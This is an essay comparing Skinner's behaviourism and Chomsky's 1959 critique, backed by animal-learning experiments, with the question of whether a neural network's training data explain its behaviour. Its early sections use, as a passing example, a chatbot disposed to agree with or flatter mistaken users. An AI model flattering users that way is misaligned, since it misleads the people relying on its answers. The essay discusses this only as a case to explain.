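# Skinner, Chomsky and whether training data explain what a neural network does

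## What does it mean to explain behaviour by a learner's history?

B. F. Skinner (1904–90) was an American psychologist and the best-known advocate of behaviourism, which tries to explain what people and animals do by their surroundings and past learning, without appeal to processes in the mind. His book *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended this approach from rats and pigeons to human speech. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in the journal *Language* in 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, Chomsky was one of behaviourism's most damaging critics.

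Skinner held that a speaker's reinforcement history explains what the speaker says. By reinforcement he meant a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely. For example, if a hungry rat gets food when it presses a lever while a light is on, it will press more often when the light is on. The reinforcement history is the record of which acts had which consequences, and in what circumstances. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, replied that this leaves out what the learner contributes. There is now a similar dispute about neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition. Their developers have a record of what each network learned from, and the dispute is about how much of the network's later behaviour that record explains.

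An explanation of behaviour has to account for a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, including ones the learner has not yet met. The rat's disposition to press when the light is on includes how it would respond to a dimmer light or a green one, even if no trial tested this. A chatbot may have a disposition to agree with mistaken users, even when they make mistakes it has not met before. No history contains all the cases, so an explanation by history has to include how the learner generalises from the cases it met to the ones it did not.

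### How a language model is made

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The wiring and the weights together determine the network's output for any input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to raise or lower some quantity, called the objective.

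For a language model the objective is, to begin with, the error in predicting the next word. More exactly, it is the error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a model may assign the highest probability to "be". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave "be" a probability of 0.9 the error is about 0.1, and if it gave 0.1 the error is about 2.3. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and then applies a rule of the form

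new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

to every weight at once. Then it takes the next batch.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the network does this over an enormous quantity of text and code. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes further training on specific datasets from training by reward. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

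*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a family of language models in unusual detail. The developers released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the final weights. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then briefly on long documents. Fine-tuning used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards. For the larger model, pretraining with its two follow-up stages took about 47 days and fine-tuning about 9, but the developers ran each fine-tuning stage several times with different settings, so the days overstate its share. Most developers disclose far less, so outsiders who explain a commercial chatbot by its training data are usually inferring the history, much as Skinner had to infer a speaker's.

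### Four things that could fix a disposition

Suppose two language models differ in some disposition: one agrees with mistaken users and the other corrects them. The difference might come from the training data, or from the objective, if only one developer rewarded answers that users liked. It might also come from built-in structure, meaning whatever a learner has before the learning under discussion. For an animal that is genes and brain; for a network it is the design, such as the number and wiring of the layers, and the starting weights. And it might come from chance. The relation is simple to write down:

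final weights = training procedure (data, objective, design, seed)

The seed is the number that fixes the random elements of a training run. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varies three of these separately: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. Hardware adds small irregularities that a seed may not control, so "seed" in the formula is best read as shorthand for all the randomness in the run.

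Starting weights appear here under two headings because they are part of what the network has before it learns anything, but their particular values are a matter of luck. What counts as built-in also depends on which stage of training is being studied. Pretraining starts from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on trillions of tokens. When a fine-tuned model behaves unexpectedly, the cause may be a "built-in" tendency that is itself an effect of earlier data.

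The way the formula is written can prejudge the dispute. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) studies how a model would change if some training examples were missing, so it treats the data as the only input and everything else, such as design and step size, as part of a fixed "learning algorithm". This is sensible for that problem. But someone who trains a hundred copies of one design on a hundred datasets will attribute every systematic difference between them to the data, because nothing else varied systematically, and will learn nothing about how much the design contributed to the behaviour of all hundred.

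### Determining, explaining and predicting

People who say that behaviour comes from training tend not to distinguish three claims. The first is that history determines a disposition, so that two learners with the same history could not differ in it. The second is that history explains the disposition. On a common account of explanation, this means that one can identify something in the history and show that the learner would have behaved differently without it. The third is that history lets us predict the disposition, so that someone with the record could work out the behaviour beforehand without running the training.

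A network's starting weights and training can determine its final weights without making them predictable in practice. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a certain point, made two copies and changed one very slightly. They then trained both on the same examples in the same order, with all other sources of randomness held equal, so that each copy's starting weights determined its final ones. Changing a single weight early enough in training reliably led the copies to different final weights, while the same change made later did not. Someone who knew the data, the objective, the design and all the starting weights, but had one weight slightly wrong, could therefore not have predicted the final weights. However, Kwok and colleagues compared the copies' weights and internal workings, and trained them until they performed about equally well.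 Two networks can have very different weights and still behave alike in most situations, so the result shows that weights can be determined yet unpredictable, but leaves open how often the same is true of dispositions.

The effect of changing the training data can sometimes be predicted. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of examples, removed random 1% portions of the training data, predicted the effect on the error for test examples, and then retrained to check. The correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 for a language model with about two billion weights, which they fine-tuned on instructions. Their method needs a training procedure in which a small change in the data has a proportionate effect. They note that many standard procedures lack this property, though one can often build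 a substitute that has it. The test was also easy, because they removed only a small random part of the data and predicted only the size of an error. It is much harder to predict how a model will act in a kind of situation that its developers never considered.

A learner's history can also explain behaviour that nobody predicted from it. Millière and Buckner observe that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training it, but that researchers can often trace a capability back to the data once it appears. If a model produces plausible chess moves and its training text included thousands of chess games, those games are a good explanation even if nobody thought of chess beforehand. Millière and Buckner also warn against the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because training minimised the error in predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all the model does.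 The objective helps explain how the weights came about, but finding out what those weights do on a new problem usually requires examining the trained model.

A learner's history can easily determine its behaviour without explaining it. A model's training, design and random seed together determine everything it is disposed to do. Because they lie behind every one of its behaviours, citing all of them doesn't explain why the model does one thing rather than another.

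### Why Chomsky wrote "(or machine)"

As Chomsky reads him, Skinner aimed in *Verbal Behavior* to predict and control speech by observing and manipulating the speaker's environment, and believed that the speaker's own contribution was trivial. Chomsky accepted that behaviour can be described as a function of "the history of inputs". An investigator who cannot examine the brain has only the record of inputs and the present response to go on, so this description, he wrote, merely defines the problem. The two sides disagree about the character and complexity of the function. Chomsky wrote that one would naturally expect predicting "the behavior of a complex organism (or machine)" to require knowledge of its internal structure as well as of the stimulation it receives.

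The parenthesis is apt because the argument applies to anything that has some structure before its first input and stores the effects of its inputs afterwards, as a neural network does. In terms of the formula, Skinner assumed that design matters so little, and the training procedure is so simple, that one can leave them out and explain behaviour from the learner's history alone. Chomsky thought one could not. The disagreement is hard to settle with children, since no one can raise the same child twice with a different brain. With networks, given enough computing time, researchers can keep the data and the objective, change the design or the seed, train again and compare the results.

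However, Chomsky's phrase "internal structure" is ambiguous when applied to a neural network. He described internal structure as the joint product of inborn structure, maturation and past experience. In a network, the phrase covers both the design, which exists before training, and the trained weights, which result from it. If one must know the design to explain the network's behaviour, then its history is an incomplete explanation. The claim that one must examine the trained weights is different. It could be true even if the data and objective had fixed every weight, because nobody can do the calculation in their head.

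### A weak claim and a strong one

Chance makes it necessary to say carefully what data and objective are supposed to settle. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, suggest that one should think of training as drawing a sample. The dataset fixes a probability distribution over possible final weights, and each training run draws one set of weights from it. (This takes the design and the objective as given.)

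The weak form of the claim is that, for a given design, the training data and objective determine how likely a model is to acquire each disposition, and that a large enough change in them changes those probabilities. The strong form is that they determine the dispositions themselves. Any random seed, and any design capable of learning the task, would then produce a model with the same dispositions, in new circumstances as well as familiar ones.

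Almost no one denies the weak form. Chomsky himself listed past experience among the sources of internal structure. The strong form is a bold empirical claim, and part of it has a convenient measure. Let f be some measurement of a trained model's behaviour, let E[f] be its average over many seeds, and let g be the best guess one can make from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of the guess in two:

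E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Better methods can shrink the first term on the right to zero. The second term is the spread between runs that differ only by chance, which no knowledge of the data will reduce. The strong form can be true of a disposition only if that spread is zero or close to it, while the weak form is compatible with any spread.

How much outputs vary between training runs depends on the data. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example barely changed the average output at a test point but made the outputs vary much more between runs. This is what we should expect if the remaining examples were compatible with several answers and chance determined which one each run produced.

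The difference between the two forms matters most when someone explains the behaviour of a single model. A deployed chatbot is one draw, while the weak form concerns the odds over many draws. Someone who says that the chatbot flatters its users because of its data, and means that the data alone were enough, would have to show that the flattery recurs when the seed and the design change. Researchers have to check this separately for each disposition. The tendency to spell common English words correctly very probably survives any change of seed, but the way a model answers a question unlike anything in its training may well change.

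## What did Skinner claim, and did laboratory animals bear it out?

Skinner's account of speech rested on experiments with rats and pigeons. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953, reissued in 2014), his textbook of the theory, the usual subject is a hungry pigeon in a box with a food tray. The experimenter chooses a height that the bird's head seldom reaches and opens the tray whenever the head goes above it. Soon the bird raises its head above that height far more often. Skinner thought that the same process, repeated in many forms over a lifetime, produces most of what people do, including what they say.

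### Operants, reinforcers and shaping

The pigeon's training differs from the better-known procedure of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who got dogs to salivate at a signal by regularly following it with food. Pavlov's dogs got the food whatever they did, but the pigeon gets it only if it raises its head, and no particular stimulus sets the movement off. Skinner called such behaviour emitted, to distinguish it from a reflex, which a stimulus elicits. He called a class of emitted acts an operant, because the acts operate on the surroundings, and he defined each class by its effect. Any movement that takes the head above the line belongs to the same operant, whichever muscles the bird uses. A single act is over once it has happened, so the experimenter can only predict how often acts of that class will occur.

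Skinner held that the only way to find out whether an event is a reinforcer is to count how often an animal does something, make the event depend on it, and count again to see whether the animal does it more often. Food usually passes this test with a hungry animal. So does turning off an electric shock, which Skinner called negative reinforcement because it takes something away. Chomsky objected that defining reinforcers this way makes the theory empty.

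When the food stops coming, the behaviour gradually dies out, which Skinner called extinction. How long this takes depends on the animal's past. A pigeon that got food for every peck stops fairly soon, while one that got food only now and then may go on for as many as 10,000 pecks. Some of Skinner's pigeons still responded at length six years after they had last received food for it. This is some of the best evidence for explaining behaviour by history, because two birds that peck at the same rate today may behave very differently once the food stops, and an observer needs the record of their training to know which will stop first.

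Reinforcement can strengthen only what an animal already does, so Skinner used shaping to explain new behaviour. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, the experimenter first gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, then only for bringing its head close, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. Skinner wrote that this usually takes two or three minutes, whereas simply waiting for a peck might take days or weeks. He compared the process to a sculptor working a lump of clay, because each stage differs little from the one before.

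He then admitted that the account was inaccurate in one respect, because the peck itself usually appears fully formed. Skinner suggested that the bird might have learned it earlier in life, or that it might be an inherited unit of pigeon behaviour, like sneezing in people. He added that such units are rare, at least among vertebrates, and that most behaviour develops out of largely undifferentiated material.

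### Schedules and signals

Outside the laboratory, few acts are reinforced every time, so Skinner studied intermittent reinforcement. A schedule is the rule for which responses are rewarded with food. On an interval schedule, the animal gets food for its first response after a certain time has passed. On a ratio schedule, it gets food after a certain number of responses. The time or number can be fixed or vary around an average.

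Each schedule of reinforcement has a characteristic effect. Pigeons on a variable-interval schedule averaging five minutes pecked two or three times a second for as long as fifteen hours, never pausing for more than about twenty seconds. That is 600 to 900 pecks for each food delivery. Ratio schedules produce higher rates, because faster pecking brings food sooner, which strengthens fast pecking. An experimenter can start by giving food for every tenth peck and work up to every hundredth, though a pigeon would never have kept pecking at that ratio from the start. If the ratio goes too high, the bird stops for long periods. With a variable ratio it may peck five times a second for hours, and Skinner pointed out that slot machines pay off on such a schedule.

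Skinner accounted for signals with what he called a three-term contingency, in which a certain response has a certain consequence on a certain occasion. The rat that presses its lever more when the light is on has learned one. Skinner's everyday example is an orchard where the red apples are sweet and all the others are sour, so people who eat there come to pick the red ones. The stimulus in a reflex forces a response, but the redness only makes picking more probable, by an amount that depends on what has followed picking in the past.

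### The matching law

The programme's most precise success came from Richard Herrnstein, a former student of Skinner's at Harvard. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement* (1961) he gave pigeons two keys to peck, each on its own variable-interval schedule, and changed how often each key paid. The birds divided their pecks in nearly the same proportion as the food:

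B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of reinforcers the bird gets from them. If the left key yields 40 reinforcers an hour and the right key 20, the law predicts that 40/60, or two thirds, of the pecks will go to the left key. A bird that makes 3,000 pecks an hour would then peck the left key 2,000 times and the right key 1,000 times, which is 50 pecks per reinforcer on each key. If the experimenter changes the rates to 45 and 15, the left key's predicted share rises to three quarters.

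The apparatus does not force this result on the bird. On a variable-interval schedule, once food has become available it waits for the next peck, so a pigeon that divided its pecks equally between the keys would still collect nearly all the food from both. Matching is therefore a fact about pigeons, and a surprising one. Herrnstein (1970), in *On the Law of Effect*, extended it to a single key by supposing that the bird always has other things to do, such as preening, which bring reinforcement of their own:

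B = k · r / (r + r₀)

In this equation k is the fastest rate at which the bird will peck and r₀ is the reinforcement it gets from everything else. If r₀ is equivalent to 20 reinforcers an hour, the bird will peck at two thirds of its maximum rate when the key delivers 40 an hour, and at four fifths when it delivers 80. The equation turned Skinner's observation that animals respond faster when reinforcement is more frequent into a testable curve.

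The fit is not always exact. Birds that can switch keys freely tend to alternate between them, so Herrnstein had to withhold food for a moment after each switch. William Baum (1974), in *On Two Types of Deviation from the Matching Law*, proposed a more general equation in which the ratio of pecks equals b(r₁/r₂)ᵃ, where b allows for a preference for one key and a for the bird's sensitivity to the difference in reinforcement. The value of a is often around 0.8. With no preference between the keys, the prediction for 40 against 20 is then about 64% instead of 67%. Two adjustable numbers make the equation easier to fit, so it is a weaker test of the theory, but the same basic regularity appears in rats pressing levers as well as in pigeons. In this one situation, the record of reinforcement alone is enough to predict quite accurately what an animal will do.

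### From pigeons to speakers

In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner defined his subject as behaviour that works through other people. A thirsty person can walk to the tap, or can say "water" to someone who will bring a glass. He classified utterances by what controls them. A mand (from "command" and "demand") is an utterance reinforced by a characteristic consequence, so it depends on what the speaker lacks or wants to escape. A child who says "water" because she is thirsty, and has got water that way before, is manding. A tact (from "contact") is an utterance controlled by an object or event that is present. If she says "water" when she sees a puddle, because adults have approved of her naming things correctly, she is tacting.

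Skinner classed a word used to ask for something (a mand) and the same word used to describe something (a tact) as different operants, so he expected that a child could learn one without the other. This prediction has some support. In *The Functional Independence of Mands and Tacts*, Lamarre and Holland (1985) taught preschool children to use "on the left" and "on the right" either to ask for something or to describe it, and found that learning one use did not at first produce the other.

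Skinner also tried to explain ordinary changes in how people talk. In *Science and Human Behavior* he describes a busy mother who does not respond to quiet requests but answers when her child raises his voice. The child gets louder, the mother gets used to it, and then only still louder requests work. Neither of them intends this, but an experimenter would use the same procedure to teach a child to be annoying.

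Skinner called *Verbal Behavior* an exercise in interpretation and did not claim to have demonstrated its account by experiment. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969) he compared it to geophysics, which explains the state of the earth's interior by laws established in the laboratory, although nobody can check that the same conditions hold down there. The comparison is fair, but it depends on the laws being general. Physicists have good reason to think that iron under pressure behaves the same way everywhere. Skinner's reason for thinking that the laws of pigeon behaviour apply to speakers was that the laboratory results had been "surprisingly free of species restrictions". There was some evidence for extending them to people. *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* reports that procedures which produce characteristic changes in small animals in Skinner's boxes produce similar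 changes in college students. However, the students were learning movements, and experimenters had chosen both the students' and the pigeons' responses because they were easy to count.

### Determinism, and genes as the work of an earlier environment

Skinner was a thorough determinist. He wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* that a science of behaviour has to assume that what a person does is the result of conditions that one can specify. He talked of probabilities of response chiefly because the observer seldom knows all the conditions. Whether someone will drink a glass of water, for example, depends on how long they have gone without water, how hot the room is, what they have eaten, and whether they suspect a practical joke. With severe enough deprivation, he thought, one could be sure that they would drink. He applied the same view to people who set out to change their own circumstances,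 writing that "the environment determines the individual even when he alters the environment."

Skinner accepted that genes matter, though many critics concluded that he thought them unimportant. In 1953 he wrote that behaviour requires an organism, which is the product of a genetic process, and that the differences between species show how much this matters. He objected to people saying without evidence that someone was "born that way". He also thought that genetic causes were of limited practical use, since nobody can change a person's genes after conception. In his novel *Walden Two*, a character remarks that the community's ten-year-olds have all had the same environment since birth, yet differ in IQ almost as much as the general population.

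Skinner's fullest treatment of inherited behaviour is *The Phylogeny and Ontogeny of Behavior* (1966), later a chapter of *Contingencies of Reinforcement*. Phylogeny is the history of a species and ontogeny that of an individual. Skinner saw no reason why some responses to the outside world should not be inherited, as digestion is. He explained inherited behaviour by natural selection, just as he explained learned behaviour by reinforcement. On his account, a spider builds a web because earlier spiders that did so caught more food and left more descendants, not in order to catch flies. Consequences select behaviour in both cases, over generations for the spider and over minutes for a pigeon learning by reinforcement. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981) he added the evolution of cultures as a further case, and claimed that selection by consequences replaces the pushes and pulls of classical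 mechanics in explaining living things.

Skinner also explained in evolutionary terms why animals can learn. In a late preface quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that inherited behaviour suits only a future that resembles the past, and that operant conditioning evolved to partly correct this. He thought that in people it had "very largely replaced natural selection".

This made his determinism entirely environmental, since the ancestors' surroundings had shaped the genes themselves. The argument is consistent and largely right about evolution, but it expands an organism's history to include its species' past. Almost any biologist, Chomsky's allies included, would accept that an organism's behaviour comes from its own past plus its species' past. But Skinner had made a more interesting claim about speakers, that the individual's own reinforcement history explains what they say.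 Evidence that inheritance partly determines the outcome counts against that claim, however the inheritance came about.

The evidence about the origins of learned and inherited behaviour also differs in quality. Skinner acknowledged in *The shaping of phylogenic behavior* (1975) that experimenters can arrange contingencies of reinforcement in the laboratory but mostly have to infer the contingencies of survival that produced inherited behaviour. They can check an explanation by reinforcement by trying it on another pigeon, but they cannot rerun the evolution of the spider.

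### Trained animals that stopped doing what paid

Keller and Marian Breland worked with Skinner during the Second World War, then went into business training animals for zoos, shops, fairs and television commercials. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They had started out confident that the laboratory principles would work anywhere, and the principles mostly did. But *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reported a series of failures that shared a pattern.

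One pig had to pick up large wooden coins and carry them to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reinforcement. At first it did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks it slowed down. It would drop a coin on the way, root at it with its snout, pick it up, toss it in the air and root at it again, until it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and was not getting enough to eat. The same thing happened with pig after pig. A raccoon learned, with difficulty, to put one coin in a metal box. When it had to deposit two, it spent minutes rubbing them together, dipping them into the box and pulling them out again. This got worse even though the rubbing never brought food.

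Chickens gave the Brelands similar trouble. In one exhibit, a chicken had to peck plastic capsules off a slide to a customer. About a fifth of the chickens began to grab the capsules instead, drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor. In another, a chicken had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half scratched at it vigorously. The Brelands gave up and advertised the bird as a dancing chicken, which might make 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day.

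The Brelands called this instinctive drift. The pig was rooting, the raccoon was rubbing as if to take the shell off a crayfish, and the chickens were treating capsules as seed pods or insects. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards similar instinctive food-getting behaviour, even when this delays or prevents the food. They blamed three unstated behaviourist assumptions: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a virtual blank slate, that differences between species are insignificant, and that any response is about as easy to condition to one stimulus as to another.

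This evidence has obvious weaknesses. The Brelands were reporting experiences from their business, there were no control groups, and they chose their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number. They gave proportions only for the chickens. They inferred that the rooting was instinctive from its resemblance to what wild or farmyard animals do. But the pigs had performed correctly under the same rule for weeks, so each pig's earlier behaviour serves as a comparison. Laziness does not explain the change, because rooting was harder work than carrying the coin, and making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse. Someone with only the reinforcement record would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

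Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) suggested an explanation. They noticed that the intrusive behaviour was closely linked to food and began before the food arrived, in the presence of things that had at first meant nothing to the animal. This looks like Pavlovian conditioning. Each time the pig deposited a coin and got fed, the coin was paired with food again, and eventually the pig treated the coin as food. If so, the same training that taught the pig to deposit coins also caused the later failure, which would explain why the failure took weeks to appear.

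### Which cues go with which consequences

John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) soon tested the Brelands' third assumption in an experiment, reported in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*. They let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a spout wired so that each lick set off a "bright-noisy" signal, a flash of light and a click. Garcia and Koelling then made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxic salt, while other rats got an electric shock while drinking. Afterwards they offered the two cues separately, as flavoured water without light or noise and plain water with them, to see which the rats would avoid.

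| Consequence of drinking | Flavoured water afterwards | Bright-noisy water afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Rats went on drinking it |
| Shock | Rats went on drinking it | Rats avoided it |

Neither half of the result would prove much alone. If the experiment had used only illness, the result might have meant only that rats pay little attention to lights and clicks while drinking. But the shocked rats learned about the lights and clicks and ignored the taste. So the rats could notice both cues and learn from both consequences, and what they learned depended on how the cues and consequences were paired. Skinner had found that even a slight delay between a response and its reinforcer lowers the rate of responding, yet Garcia and his colleagues went on to show that rats will avoid a taste when the illness comes more than an hour later.

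Rats show this kind of bias when they are only a day old. In *Selective Associations in One-Day-Old Rats*, Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found that newborns learned to avoid a taste after illness but not after shock, and a texture after shock but not after illness. An environmentalist could argue that adult rats learn the bias from their many meals, because stomach trouble may have followed odd tastes and never clicks. But the newborns had almost no such experience, and it is hard to see what meals could have taught them the bias in a day.

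What an animal learns from an experience also depends on its species. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral (1971), in *Illness-Induced Aversions in Rat and Quail*, gave rats and quail water that was blue and sour, and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but drank blue water freely. The quail avoided blue water even more strongly than sour water. The difference makes sense because quail find their food by sight, though that explanation is, as Skinner said of such cases, an inference.

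### Pigeons that peck although it costs them food

The most awkward result for Skinner involved his favourite animal and response, a pigeon pecking a key. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-Shaping of the Pigeon's Key-Peck*, found that pigeons start pecking a key without being shaped. If the key lights up for a few seconds before each delivery of grain, the bird begins to peck the lit key, although the grain comes whether it pecks or not. Accidental reinforcement could still explain this, because if a bird happened to peck just before the food arrived, the food would strengthen the pecking even though the peck had not caused the delivery.

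Skinner had proposed this kind of explanation himself. In a 1948 experiment, he gave pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them developed an odd ritual, such as turning in circles. He called this behavior superstition.

David and Harriet Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, removed this possibility by making pecks cancel the food. If the pigeon left the lit key alone, grain followed. If it pecked, the light went out and no grain came on that trial. Grain therefore always followed something other than a peck, so accidental reinforcement could only strengthen other behaviour. The birds still pecked on many of the trials and lost a good deal of food.

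The behaviourists' best reply is that this pecking was never an operant. Skinner had always recognised two kinds of conditioning, and the lit key signalled grain just as Pavlov's signal told of food for his dogs. *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers* (Jenkins and Moore, 1973) strongly supports this reply. Pigeons struck the key as if seizing a seed when it preceded grain, and made movements like drinking when it preceded water. The form of the movement depended on what the key predicted, and its consequences did not need to have selected it.

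I think the reply is correct — but it is expensive.

Before 1968 the key-peck was the standard example of an operant, and most of Skinner's curves for pigeons record it. If the same movement can be an operant in one experiment and a Pavlovian response in another, an observer can't tell which law applies from the movement and the food alone. They have to change the consequences to find out, and the answer will vary with the species and the kind of reinforcer.

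### The behaviourists' replies, and what remains of the general law

Marian Breland Bailey recalled, in remarks published by CattleDog Publishing, that Skinner at first thought she and her husband were abandoning the analysis of behaviour, but that they later reconciled with him. In 1966 he denied the charge about the blank slate, writing that "no reputable student of animal behavior" had ever held the three assumptions. According to David Palmer's foreword to *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner found the Brelands' conclusions plausible and not disturbing. He pointed out that behaviour shaped in the laboratory can also interfere with normal eating.

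Skinner did not believe in a blank slate, and in 1953 he suggested that pecking might be an inherited unit. Palmer blames the misunderstanding of his view partly on his success, because he could shape arbitrary behaviour so quickly that only the animal's anatomy seemed to limit what he could teach it. But Skinner had also written that inherited units are rare among vertebrates and that his results were surprisingly free of species restrictions, and he had used this to justify going from pigeons to speech. He could not accept the Brelands' findings calmly without giving up part of this position.

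Skinner's more general answer was that we should not ask whether behaviour is instinctive or learned. He wrote that the important issue is the empirical one of which variables the behaviour is a function of. Midgley (1997) quotes him in 1988 rejecting any strict dichotomy between the two kinds of behaviour, while insisting that the two kinds of contingency are easy to tell apart. Later behaviour analysts went further, and *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* treats evolution as the only way to understand the peculiarities and constraints of conditioning. This is a good research programme, but adopting it means conceding the point at issue, because some of the relevant variables lie outside anything that has happened to the animal.

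Reinforcement changes the frequency of a response in a regular way when the species, response, cue and consequence suit one another, and the matching law shows how exact the regularity can be. The Brelands, who earned their living by conditioning, said they did not mean to disparage it. But the reinforcement record does not show which responses, cues and consequences suit one another, so one has to study the animal to find out. John Staddon, who trained in the Harvard pigeon laboratory and calls himself a behaviourist, reached a similar verdict in *Behaviorism*. He thinks Skinner's experimental methods and discoveries may be the most important developments in twentieth-century psychology, but that Skinner was rash to extrapolate from them to education, law and parenthood.

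Extrapolating from laboratory animals to speech is particularly doubtful. The Brelands listed, among minor failures, the great difficulty of conditioning animals of many species to make sounds for food. The response closest to talking was thus among those that reinforcement controlled worst. Skinner later suggested that the human species became more social when its vocal muscles came under operant control. On this account, an inherited change had to come before anyone could learn to speak by reinforcement, so he and Chomsky disagree about how much else the child inherits.

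## When is an explanation by past training empty?

In a pigeon experiment, the stimulus, response and reinforcer are clear because the experimenter chose them, but nobody chooses them in ordinary conversation. To explain a remark by the speaker's reinforcement history, one has to identify which feature of the situation prompted it and which past events strengthened it. Chomsky's main argument in his 1959 review is that Skinner had no way to do this. With their laboratory meanings, "stimulus" and "reinforcement" apply to almost nothing that people say. If the terms are broadened to cover ordinary speech, one can identify the stimulus and reinforcement only after hearing what the person said.

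### The painting that prompts "Dutch"

Skinner held that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", very subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the person had remarked instead that the picture clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or reminded them of last summer's camping trip. Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting was in control. There will always be one, because an object has as many properties as there are ways of describing it. We identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the account fits any of these remarks equally well and does not help predict which one the person will make.

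Skinner had used a stricter definition in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), where something counted as a stimulus or a response only if there was a regular, repeatable relation between the two. Chomsky objected that this makes behaviour lawful only because whatever isn't lawful doesn't count, which excludes most of what an animal does. On a broad definition, he argued, any event the animal can detect is a stimulus and anything it does is a response, but then nobody has shown that behaviour is lawful. He thought Skinner claimed the rigour of the strict definition while using the terms as widely as the broad one allows.

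Names and requests raise the same problem. Skinner wrote that a proper noun is under the control of a specific person or thing. But Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" although neither had ever stimulated him, and people are no more likely to say a friend's full name when the friend is standing in front of them. Deprivation is supposed to control requests. In the box, deprivation means hours without food, but when someone at dinner says "pass the salt", the only evidence of salt deprivation is that they asked for salt.

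### Reinforcers that never arrive

Skinner's law of conditioning, also called the law of effect, holds that if a reinforcing stimulus follows an operant, the operant gets stronger. He identified reinforcers by this same effect, so the law amounts to the tautology that whatever strengthens behaviour strengthens behaviour. Chomsky did not object to the definition in the study of schedules, where the experimenter already knows that grain reinforces the behaviour of hungry pigeons and wants to find out how its timing affects that behaviour. He thought the definition useless outside the laboratory unless one could say which events are reinforcing, and in what circumstances.

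Chomsky went through the examples in *Verbal Behavior* to show that Skinner had not done this. According to Skinner, an artist is reinforced by the effect of his works on other people, and a writer by readers who may live centuries later. Someone who hears non-existent words in a baby's babbling is reinforced by hearing them, and thinking automatically reinforces the thinker. In some of these cases the reinforcing event never reaches the person, and in others the person only hopes for it. Chomsky concluded that calling something reinforcing had become another way of saying that somebody wants it, likes it or wishes it were so.

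A footnote to the review describes a child who watches an adult use a comb and then tries to comb his own hair, though nobody has taught or rewarded him. A defender of the theory can say that the child finds combing reinforcing, or that it is reinforcing to behave like a reinforcing adult. Since this kind of explanation fits any act, no experiment on unrewarded learning could count against the theory.

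Chomsky allowed that Skinner's terms have some literal uses in speech. In several dozen experiments, the experimenter said "good" whenever the subject produced a chosen kind of response, such as a plural noun. In most of them, the subject went on to produce more of these responses, usually without noticing. The experimenter picked the response and the consequence first and then counted the responses. Chomsky did not see what insight this gave into normal conversation.

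### Learning without reward

The claim that learning requires reinforcement has some content if one defines reinforcement independently of the learning. The usual independent definition was that a reinforcer is whatever reduces a drive such as hunger. Skinner rejected that definition, as Chomsky acknowledged, so evidence against it weakened other behaviourists' theories more than his.

In an experiment by Blodgett, rats explored a maze without reward. When food then appeared, their errors dropped markedly compared with rats that had not explored, so they had apparently already learned the layout. Defenders of drive reduction answered that exploring must satisfy an exploratory drive, but they would have had to keep adding drives to explain other results. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window, and solved mechanical puzzles that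 experimenters had simply left in their cages. Imprinting was even harder to explain this way. In some species, young birds follow a moving object seen at a certain early age and soon prefer it to other objects, with no observable reward. Chomsky called this the most striking evidence for an innate disposition to learn in a certain direction.

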